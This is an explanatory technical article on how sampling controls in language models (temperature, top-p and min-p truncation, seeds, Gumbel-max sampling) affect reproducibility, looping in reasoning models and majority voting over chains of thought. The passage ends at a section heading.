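# Does limiting sampling randomness change how language models reason, explore and vary?

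## Where the randomness comes from and three ways to limit it

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one. The pick usually depends on a random number, so the same question can get different answers. People who build or study these systems often try to limit that randomness to get steadier answers, repeat an experiment exactly, or compare two models without chance affecting the result.

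Researchers disagree about how far to limit randomness. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that engineers should treat different responses to identical requests as a bug and fix it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues disagreed in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). They argued that a model represents a range of possible answers, and that a system that always returns one of them hides both what the model can do and how it fails. The dispute is partly over the word "deterministic", which has several meanings. Lowering the temperature, fixing the seed and linking the random numbers of several samples all limit randomness, but have quite different effects on the text.

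### One step of generation

At each step, the network takes the context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and computes a score called a logit for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same context, weights and arithmetic give the same scores, and that randomness enters only when the sampler uses them to choose a token.

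A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, it reads:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are about 6, 3 and 1, so their probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing T is equivalent to raising each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. That means squaring the probabilities at T = 0.5 and taking their square roots at T = 2 before rescaling.

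| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Ten steps in a row all give the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06% |

The last column assumes that every step is like this one, which is never true of real text, but it shows how a modest change per token compounds. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) makes the same point to explain why sampled text almost never consists of the most likely token at every step.

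As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring token. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, although tiny rounding differences on a busy server can still change which token is picked when the top scores are nearly tied.

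Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another opening token has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first sequence, with a joint probability of 0.30, even though the second has 0.36. It also tends to fall into loops, because once a phrase has appeared, the context makes the same phrase even more likely.

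After the sampler picks a token, it appends the token to the context and repeats the step, so one different token changes every score that follows. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent, a model that can call software tools. At T = 1, the agent's next token begins a call to look up an order with probability 0.64 and a call to escalate the case to a human with probability 0.20. At T = 0.5, those probabilities become 0.87 and 0.09, so a setting that seems to affect only style also changes how often customers reach a person.

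### Cutting off the tail

Temperature never removes a token. Even at T = 0.5, the third token in the table keeps a 2% chance, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ puts their combined probability at a few percent in a typical step. At 3% per step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to contain at least one of them. Truncation sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

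The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the k most likely tokens, but k is the same in every context. A k of 40 keeps 39 unsuitable tokens after "The capital of France is", which has one sensible continuation, and may still exclude good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, adapts to the context by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token, so a setting of 0.1 removes any token less than a tenth as likely as that one.

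Top-p and min-p both use probabilities to decide which tokens to keep, so changing the temperature can change which tokens remain. In the three-token example, top-p with p = 0.85 keeps two tokens at T = 1, because 0.6 + 0.3 exceeds 0.85. At T = 2 the first two add up to only 0.81, so top-p keeps the third as well. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes this as a confusion of two effects: a higher temperature spreads the choice among plausible tokens, which people usually want, but also admits unwanted noise from the tail. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because rescaling never alters their ranking.

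The order of operations therefore matters. In the example, truncating before applying T = 2 leaves two tokens, with probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41, while applying T = 2 first leaves three, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Aboulalaâ describes applying temperature first as the convention, but llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, truncates first by default. The order may make little difference at ordinary settings. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested both orders at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 and found that accuracy differed by at most 4 percentage points.

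La Rosa's experiments also suggest that some models may not need truncation. No truncation rule beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 on the models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose, but every rule helped the models whose accuracy collapsed at 1.3. So the worry that one stray token derails everything after it applies to some models much more than others. The test used only 50 questions per task, though, and could have missed a gain of up to 9 points.

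"Default settings" can refer to different distributions. La Rosa found a default temperature of 0.6 in the files of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

### Making the draw

The textbook way to pick a token from the final distribution is inverse-CDF sampling, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. In the example at T = 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.6, the second 0.6 to 0.9 and the third 0.9 to 1. The sampler then draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose interval contains it, so a draw of 0.70 gives the second token.

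The other method is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a separate uniform number u and converts it into a noise value g = −ln(−ln u). It divides the token's score by T, adds g, and returns the token with the largest total. If the three uniform numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the noise values are 0.37, 1.50 and −0.19. At T = 1 the totals are 2.16, 2.60 and −0.19, so the sampler returns the second token.

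Aboulalaâ proves with a short integral that this gives the right frequencies, but an analogy with alarm clocks is more intuitive. If you flip the sign of each total and take the exponential, the result behaves exactly like the waiting time until a random alarm clock rings, where the clock for a token with score z rings at an average rate of exp(z/T). The token with the largest total has the clock that rings first. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

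Most modern engines for running models use the Gumbel form because it suits graphics processors, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The processor doesn't have to compute the probabilities or add them up. It can split the vocabulary into blocks, find the winning token in each and compare the winners. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to cut the time per token by up to 10% without approximation.

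The two methods select tokens with the same frequencies, but they can pick different tokens at any given step. One uses a single random number per step and the other uses one per vocabulary token, so the same seed will generally produce different text in two engines that use different methods, even if both sample correctly.

### Changing the distribution, fixing the draw, linking the samples

Temperature and truncation change the distribution that tokens are sampled from. In a thousand samples from the three-token example, the third token appears about 100 times at T = 1 and about 20 times at T = 0.5.

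A seed is the starting number of a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by that number. Suppose three seeds give 0.15, 0.70 and 0.95 as their first uniform numbers. With inverse-CDF sampling at T = 1, they pick the first, second and third token respectively, and do so on every rerun. Over many seeds, the three tokens are still picked about 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the same as without fixed seeds. Fixing the seed therefore makes a sampler at T = 1 repeatable without changing the token probabilities, so its output can still vary from one seed to another.

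The two controls interact because the temperature affects which token a fixed draw picks. If the draw stays at 0.70 and the temperature drops to 0.5, the first token's interval extends to 0.78, so the pick changes from the second token to the first. The pick changes the same way with the Gumbel numbers above, since the totals at T = 0.5 are 3.95 for the first token and 3.70 for the second.

Working systems support this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler for SGLang, an open-source engine, that computes its Gumbel noise deterministically from the seed, so the same input and seed give the same sample at any temperature. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026), on a method that speeds up generation by drafting tokens ahead of time, reports two sets of five runs. The share of drafted tokens that the model accepted was identical across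 the five runs that used the same seed. It varied when each run used a different seed, but the averages stayed close to the main results.

Because the random draw is separate from the distribution, researchers can also store it and reuse it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise behind a piece of text, edits the model's input, and applies the same noise to the model's new scores. Any change in the text then comes from the edit, not new randomness.

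Karvonen and colleagues had a second party recompute a provider's tokens with the same seed, and over 98% matched despite rounding differences between machines. The second party recomputed each token from the provider's own preceding text, so one mismatch couldn't spread to the next. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often whole answers would match. If two machines wrote their own answers and each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, only about one 300-token answer in 400 would match from start to finish.

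The remaining constraint, coordination, applies only to a set of samples. Two tokens drawn from the example at T = 1 with independent random numbers agree 46% of the time. If both are drawn with the same uniform number u, they always agree. If one is drawn with u and the other with 1 − u, they agree only 20% of the time. Coordination changes how the samples relate to each other, but each sample on its own still follows the 60/30/10 split in all three cases.

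Some models don't offer these controls. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured 205 models and found 33 with no working temperature setting, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some of the 33 reject the parameter. Others accept it but silently ignore it, which is worse because users may assume it took effect. Another 25 models take no seed. Where OpenAI does offer a seed, it promises only "(mostly) deterministic outputs" in *Advanced usage*. A user on the company's forum reported, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that one of its interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and a newer one lacks it.

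### Three senses of "the same output"

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards that a system might meet. The strictest is bitwise determinism, which requires that identical requests get identical outputs, character for character, whatever else the server is doing. Distributional reproducibility requires only that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same over many runs. The third, which they call semantic stability, requires that the answer or its practical implications stay the same even if the wording varies.

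vLLM can meet the first demand. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* shows a request at temperature 0.7 with seed 42 that returns the same text regardless of which other requests the server handles at the same time. vLLM's *Reproducibility* limits this guarantee to the same hardware and software version, so it doesn't meet the stricter demand for identical text across different hardware or versions.

Dai and Fan's results meet the second standard but fail the first. They asked models to count identical items in ever longer lists and estimated the length at which each model starts getting most counts wrong. For nine models with no temperature control, they repeated the scan five times around that length. Individual replies agreed between scans about as often as independent draws would, but the estimated length varied little, with a standard deviation between 0.7% and 6% of its value. The estimates varied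 more when scans started from much shorter lists, with a standard deviation of up to 12% in one of the two models tested this way.

Meaning can be stable without the other two. If a provider lowers its default temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, the distribution of phrasings in replies to a question about the capital of Australia will change, but every reply will still name Canberra. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, varied much less between runs than the text around them.

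They present the three as points on a spectrum, which is right for exact repeats of one request but not once anything changes. The support agent with a fixed seed may escalate the same case every time, while most other seeds would have had it look up the order. Its output is bitwise deterministic, but its decision still depends on the seed. This is easy to miss in vLLM, because the seed defaults to 0 and separate runs stay consistent even above temperature zero. Someone who reruns a script ten times and gets ten identical answers has seen only one draw from the possible answers.

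Joshi and colleagues' definition also has a problem. It lists "no sampling" as a requirement for bitwise determinism, but the seeded samplers in SGLang and vLLM meet the bitwise standard while sampling. Several of their objections to determinism are really objections to having one output per prompt, and changing the seed restores variety. Those objections apply to greedy decoding and to a seed that nobody ever changes, but they have much less force against repeatable computation in general.

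Which standard matters depends on the job. Answering a factual question, filling in a database field or checking that a software update broke nothing calls for one output, so a low temperature or a fixed seed removes little useful variety. Other jobs need many different outputs: voting over several lines of reasoning, keeping the best of many attempts, producing practice material for reinforcement learning, collecting ideas, or looking for rare unsafe replies. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) generated 1,024 attempts per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, but only one at temperature 0, where further attempts would have been copies. Sending 1,024 separate requests with the same seed would also produce copies, at any temperature. Giving each request its own recorded seed avoids this and keeps the whole set repeatable.

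## Setting the temperature for a single chain of thought

Recent tests give limited support to the theory that randomness can only do harm when a model writes a single chain of thought, the reasoning text before its final answer. Many people use temperature 0 for this reason, but accuracy often hardly changes between 0 and 1. Low temperatures help some models on tasks that demand exact output, but they also trap some reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought) in loops that never reach an answer.

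### Accuracy between 0 and 1

In 2024, Renze and Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems with five prompting techniques. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026). Those models lacked the long built-in reasoning that is now common, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

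A newer comparison gave a similar result, at least for recalling facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether a person was born on 26 or 27 August. A complete answer had to include both versions. They ran Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B on the same 1,094 questions at T = 0 and T = 1, keeping everything else fixed. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, and not always in the same direction.

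Pan and colleagues' results also give some evidence against widespread looping at T = 0. They counted a generation that broke down as a failed answer, so widespread looping would have raised the failure rate. At T = 0, the rate fell slightly for three of the models and rose by 0.9 points for Gemma. But the models were recalling dates, and their final answers were at most three sentences long, so this is weak evidence about looping in long derivations.

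Engineering tasks gave a less uniform result. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn written descriptions of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, into working simulation code. A program compared each simulation with an expert's version, and a simulation failed if even one mass or joint axis was wrong. A full run has 1,000 tasks, made by filling each of 50 templates with 20 sets of random parameters. They tested six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1.

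Temperature barely affected the two Gemma 4 models. The others got worse as it rose when they answered without extended reasoning. The weakest of the six, ministral-3:14b, fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1, a drop too large to blame on chance. But with more reasoning switched on, gpt-oss:20b improved as the temperature rose. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe this as typical of reasoning models, but the only evidence for it in their temperature test comes from this one model.

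Sampling at T = 1 can spoil output that must be exact, because small chances of error accumulate. Suppose a script has 100 places where only one token is correct, and at each the model gives that token a probability of 0.99 and one wrong token 0.01. At T = 1, the whole script comes out right 37% of the time. At T = 0.5, the chance of an error at each place falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the script comes out right 99% of the time. A model whose probabilities at those places are already much closer to 1 would gain almost nothing from the lower temperature, which may be the case for Gemma 4. If the most likely token is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the mistake more likely.

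The claim that a moderate temperature is best has much weaker support. Salah and Muneer gave Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with two kinds of prompt, with reasoning on and off, and at four temperatures. They collected one response per combination, so each temperature has 156 answers:

| Temperature | Correct, all settings (of 156) | Correct, reasoning on (of 78) | Correct, reasoning off (of 78) |
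|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 46 | 43 | 3 |

Moderate temperatures produced one more correct answer than greedy decoding. With samples of this size, chance alone often produces gaps of five percentage points, or about eight answers. Salah and Muneer also report that the benefit of reasoning grows from 6-fold at T = 0 to 14.3-fold at T = 1. Nearly all of that growth comes from the last column, where the count without reasoning drops from seven to three. With reasoning on, the count rises from 42 to 43. The safer reading is that temperature made no measurable difference to Grok-4.1 with reasoning on.

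These results don't extend to temperatures above 1. Some of the models in La Rosa's experiments, described earlier, held up at 1.0 but collapsed at 1.3. Even when the average doesn't change, a model can do better on some questions at one temperature and on others at another, which matters more when sampling many attempts per question.

### Loops under greedy decoding

The clearest case against temperature 0 comes from Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a budget of about 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens)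 at least 20 times.

| Model | Responses that loop at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and within a family the larger models looped less. Repeated greedy responses to one problem are often nearly identical, so the sample behind these percentages is closer to 60 independent problems than to 1,200 independent responses. The small differences between models are therefore weak evidence, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The pattern also held for the Qwen and OpenThinker families on 198 graduate-level science questions.

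Models generally looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at T = 0.8 and compared the easiest third with the hardest third. At T = 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 13% of responses to easy problems and 51% of responses to hard ones. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the token limit.

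The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3 and QwQ-32B, the model it was distilled from. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". If the student learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop about as often. But the 1.5B student loops in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a main cause of looping. They propose two ways such errors cause loops.

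#### Risk aversion

Suppose at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − p and restates something it has already established with probability p. Restating is easy to learn because it works the same way in every proof, but the right next step depends on the problem. Suppose also that there are n equally common kinds of problem that the student can't tell apart, each with its own right step.

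Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in the teacher's text. Across all the problems, the teacher restates with frequency p and takes each of the n possible steps forward with frequency (1 − p)/n. Pipis and colleagues prove that the student fits the text best when it matches these frequencies. It then gives restating the full probability p but divides the probability of moving forward, 1 − p, among the n steps.

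With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student restates with probability 0.3 and takes each forward step with probability only 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore always picks restating, and because restating leads back to the same decision, the student never moves forward. This happens whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here. With the teacher's probabilities, greedy decoding would always move forward, since the right step has a probability of 0.7.

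Raising the temperature makes the forward steps more likely. In this example, the student restates 90% of the time at T = 0.2, 48% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 1. But even at T = 1, the right step has a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.7 under the teacher. The student gets out of the loop but then spends a long time on wrong steps.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small transformer, with about 85 million parameters, to find routes on a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a hub with five spokes, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. Choosing the right spoke is hard to learn, while jumping back is easy. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for choosing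 a spoke at random.

In a version where the training routes sometimes tried a wrong spoke first, the model reached the goal in 72% of tests at T = 1, but its routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Shortening the spokes, which makes the right choice easier to learn, almost eliminated looping even at T = 0.

#### Errors that recur

Loops can also form when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training routes followed one of the five spokes at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. A perfect learner would give each spoke a probability of 0.2. The trained model was off by a few hundredths, and its errors persisted. The same spoke had the highest probability on consecutive visits to the hub 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable spoke, so the model often repeated the same choice. It visited its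 most-used spoke almost 12 times per test on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

The spoke with the second-highest probability also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never picks that spoke, which suggests that the model was not just copying its own earlier choice.

Here accuracy rose to about 99% at every positive temperature tested, and at T = 1 the routes were as long as a perfect learner's. So how much a higher temperature can repair depends on the size of the underlying errors. Sampling removes the loop whether the probabilities are slightly or badly off, but it leaves the chain too long when the right step has far too little probability. The open reasoning models resemble this worse case, because the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, when few of their responses looped.

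Changing the training data also worked. When the training routes slightly favoured untried spokes, greedy decoding reached the goal every time and never repeated a spoke.

#### Loops in real text

In two looping responses from OpenThinker3 1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued, consistent with the self-reinforcement described earlier. A temperature high enough to prevent a loop may therefore be too low to break one that has already started.

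One of the two responses looks like risk aversion. The problem is to find the probability that the last word contains G when twelve letters are paired into alphabetised two-letter words. The model kept restating that the letters of each word are in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained a useful insight. The student produced 1 continuation with a useful insight at T = 0.7 and 8 at T = 1, while the teacher produced 34 and 32.

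In the other response, the model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. A higher temperature barely helped there, as the student escaped the contradiction in 19 of 50 continuations at T = 0.7 and 21 of 50 at T = 1. The teacher escaped in 50 and 48. These are only two examples, and real reasoning doesn't divide into steps as neatly as the graph task does, so the two mechanisms are plausible but not established explanations for real loops.

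#### Heavily compressed models

Damage to a trained model can have a similar effect. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues compressed two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per weight to 2 and compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.6 in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026). The accuracies match their main results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

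| Model at 2 bits | Temperature | Accuracy | Looped | Hit the token limit | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

Sampling raised the 32B model's accuracy by 4.4 points, but each setting was run only once, so part of the gain could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the drops in looping and in exhausted budgets, which are too large. The uncompressed model scored 93%, so sampling recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to compression, and it did almost nothing for the 8B model.

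Acting on the loops directly worked better. Alimaskina and colleagues checked for repeated text during generation. If the model had given an answer before the loop, they stopped generation and returned that answer. Otherwise, they reran the problem on the uncompressed model. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.2% for the 32B model and from 17.2% to 74.2% for the 8B model, although much of the 8B model's gain came from rerunning problems on the uncompressed version.

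### Likely tokens and likely answers

As shown earlier, greedy decoding can miss the most likely whole answer. Sampling at any low temperature can miss it too. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compares low-temperature sampling with the "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Lowering the temperature to 1/α does the same to the probability of each token separately.

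We'll call the two opening tokens in the earlier example A (probability 0.6) and B (0.4), and assume each has two possible endings. The endings have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after A, and 0.9 and 0.1 after B.

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | Whole answers squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, either ending (each) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| B, common ending | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
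| B, rare ending | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of the most likely answer, B with its common ending. At the first step the sampler uses only the probabilities of A and B, so a lower temperature favours A more strongly, even though B leads to a nearly certain ending. The token-by-token method divides by a separate rescaling factor at each step. These factors depend on the preceding text, so in general no single temperature reproduces the power distribution.

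A method that did favour the most probable answers would be useful only if those answers were more often right. Zenn and Geiping tested this with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were often more accurate, and this link was strongest in mathematics. But when they changed a method's settings to get more probable answers, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method beat ordinary low-temperature sampling on every benchmark, even at its best setting.

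They also drew 32 answers to each question at T = 0.25 and checked whether the more probable ones were right more often. On average they were not, except on the mathematics benchmark. The relationship also tended to be stronger on questions that the model mostly got right. This is likely because probability mostly reflects how easy a question is. A model gives confident, correct answers to easy questions and hesitant, wrong ones to hard questions, but its confidence is little help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

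Zenn and Geiping show that, for the power distribution, as α increases, the average of any feature of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that feature and the log-probability of the answer. When the feature is correctness, this means that favouring likelier answers to a question raises accuracy only if the correct answers are already the likelier ones. Most of their tests limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched extended reasoning off, so the result may not carry over to long chains of thought. Loops are another reason for caution with long chains, since a looping model gives its own repetition a probability close to 1.

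### What the makers recommend

The makers of several open models recommend sampling. Pan and colleagues list the recommended settings for Qwen3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 4, OLMo and GPT-OSS. Alimaskina and colleagues give the temperature for Qwen3. Salah and Muneer give the range for DeepSeek-R1 and report that DeepSeek chose it to prevent endless repetition.

| Model | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
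| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | not listed |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | not listed |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 0.6 | top-p 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5 and 3.6, reasoning on | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.0 | none (top-p 1.0) |

Qwen's recommended temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0 between model generations. The effect of a temperature depends on the truncation used with it, so T = 1 with a top-k of 20 is less random than T = 1 alone. The recommendation also assumes ordinary use of the model. Gerstmayr and colleagues got better results from most of their models at T = 0 when they switched reasoning off.

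Users can't set the temperature of many proprietary models. In the measurements described earlier, Dai and Fan found no working temperature control in OpenAI's GPT-5 family or in Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward. Pan and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for every model they used through an API, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If Dai and Fan are right, that setting probably had no effect on those two models, so the two models' scores can't be assumed to reflect greedy decoding.

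### Choosing a setting

A sensible starting point is the developer's recommended temperature when reasoning is on, and T = 0 when reasoning is off and the output has to be exact. This choice can be checked by running the same questions at three temperatures, such as 0, 0.6 and 1.0, with the same prompt, truncation, reasoning mode and token budget. It is easy to change two settings at once by accident. Gerstmayr and colleagues compared reasoning on and off using the default temperature for one and 0 for the other, so the difference they found may partly be an effect of temperature. Asking the model for a random word 20 times at each temperature can help confirm that it responds to the setting at all.

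The number of questions matters more than most published comparisons suggest. For a model that gets about half of its answers right, reliably detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points between two temperatures takes about 400 independent answers at each temperature, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,600. Using the same questions at both temperatures reduces these numbers, because only the questions with different outcomes count. If the model answers 100 questions correctly at exactly one of the two temperatures, chance could explain a split of up to about 60 to 40.

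Running each question four or five times with different seeds shows how much a single run's score depends on luck, and averaging the runs gives a steadier score for each question. Extra runs can't make up for a small set of questions. At T = 0 most repeats are nearly identical, so two runs are usually enough to reveal any variation caused by the server's hardware or numerical precision.

Accuracy alone can miss a looping problem, so each run should also record:

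- **Repeated text.** The criterion of Pipis and colleagues, the same 30-gram at least 20 times, suits a count after the run. A looser rule of the same 10-gram ten times raised QwQ-32B's apparent looping rate from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless reuse of a formula. For stopping a loop while it happens, Alimaskina and colleagues look for a 20-gram that appears at least four times within the last 1,024 tokens.
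- **Exhausted budgets.** This means the share of responses that reach the token limit or never finish their reasoning. The test needs the same limit as real use, because a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens cuts loops off early and hides most of their cost.
- **Length.** A higher average with an unchanged median points to a few runaway responses. If both rise, the typical response has become longer too. Longer responses with no gain in accuracy suggest wasted reasoning.

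If these signs appear at T = 0 and fade at 0.6 or 1.0, the higher temperature is the better setting, even if accuracy looks the same on a short test. If the loops stop but the responses stay long and often wrong, a better-trained or less compressed model will probably help more than adjusting the temperature further. The same applies if a model loops at every temperature, as the 2-bit Qwen3-8B did.

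## Voting over several chains of thought

A system can sample several chains of thought and return the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, needs randomness because identical chains all give the same answer. It works when the model reaches the right answer more often than any other, even if that is less than half the time. If the model reaches a particular wrong answer most often, sampling more chains makes the system more likely to return it.

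### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to reason before answering, sampled many chains, and counted only the final answers. One of their examples asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding produced a chain that left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains subtracted in different orders and both reached the right answer, 25. The method relies on different correct chains reaching the same answer while mistaken chains reach different ones.

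Voting over 40 chains per question, sampled at T = 0.7, raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% under greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues also tried to get varied votes without sampling, by running greedy decoding on an older model, LaMDA, with the worked examples in its prompt shuffled into 40 different orders. Voting over those answers scored 19.2%, compared with 17.1% for one greedy answer and 27.7% for voting over 40 sampled chains. These models are long outdated, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current ones.

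*Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that greedy chains would all give the same answer. Sampled chains that share one seed would also give the same answer, and their agreement could be mistaken for confidence.

The count also has to treat equivalent answers as one. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are the same number. A program that compares only the text splits the votes for the right answer between its different forms, so a wrong answer may win.

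### Vote arithmetic

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is independently right with probability 0.6. Three chains are all right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so a majority vote is right with probability 0.648. If each chain is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.352.

With more than two possible answers, the result of the vote depends on how the errors are spread among the wrong answers. In the last column below, the right answer again has a probability of 40%, but the other 60% is split equally among twelve wrong answers. Ties are broken at random.

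| Votes | Right 60%, one wrong answer 40% | Right 40%, one wrong answer 60% | Right 40%, twelve wrong answers 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the law of large numbers. As votes accumulate, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the most likely answer wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that voting accuracy on a question falls to zero if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

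Voting needs fewer chains of thought when the right answer is much more probable than the next most likely one. For a question with M possible answers, Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that if the right answer's probability exceeds every other answer's by at least θ, a vote over n chains picks a wrong answer with probability at most (M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2). Because θ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of chains needed for the same guarantee.

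### What "correlated errors" means

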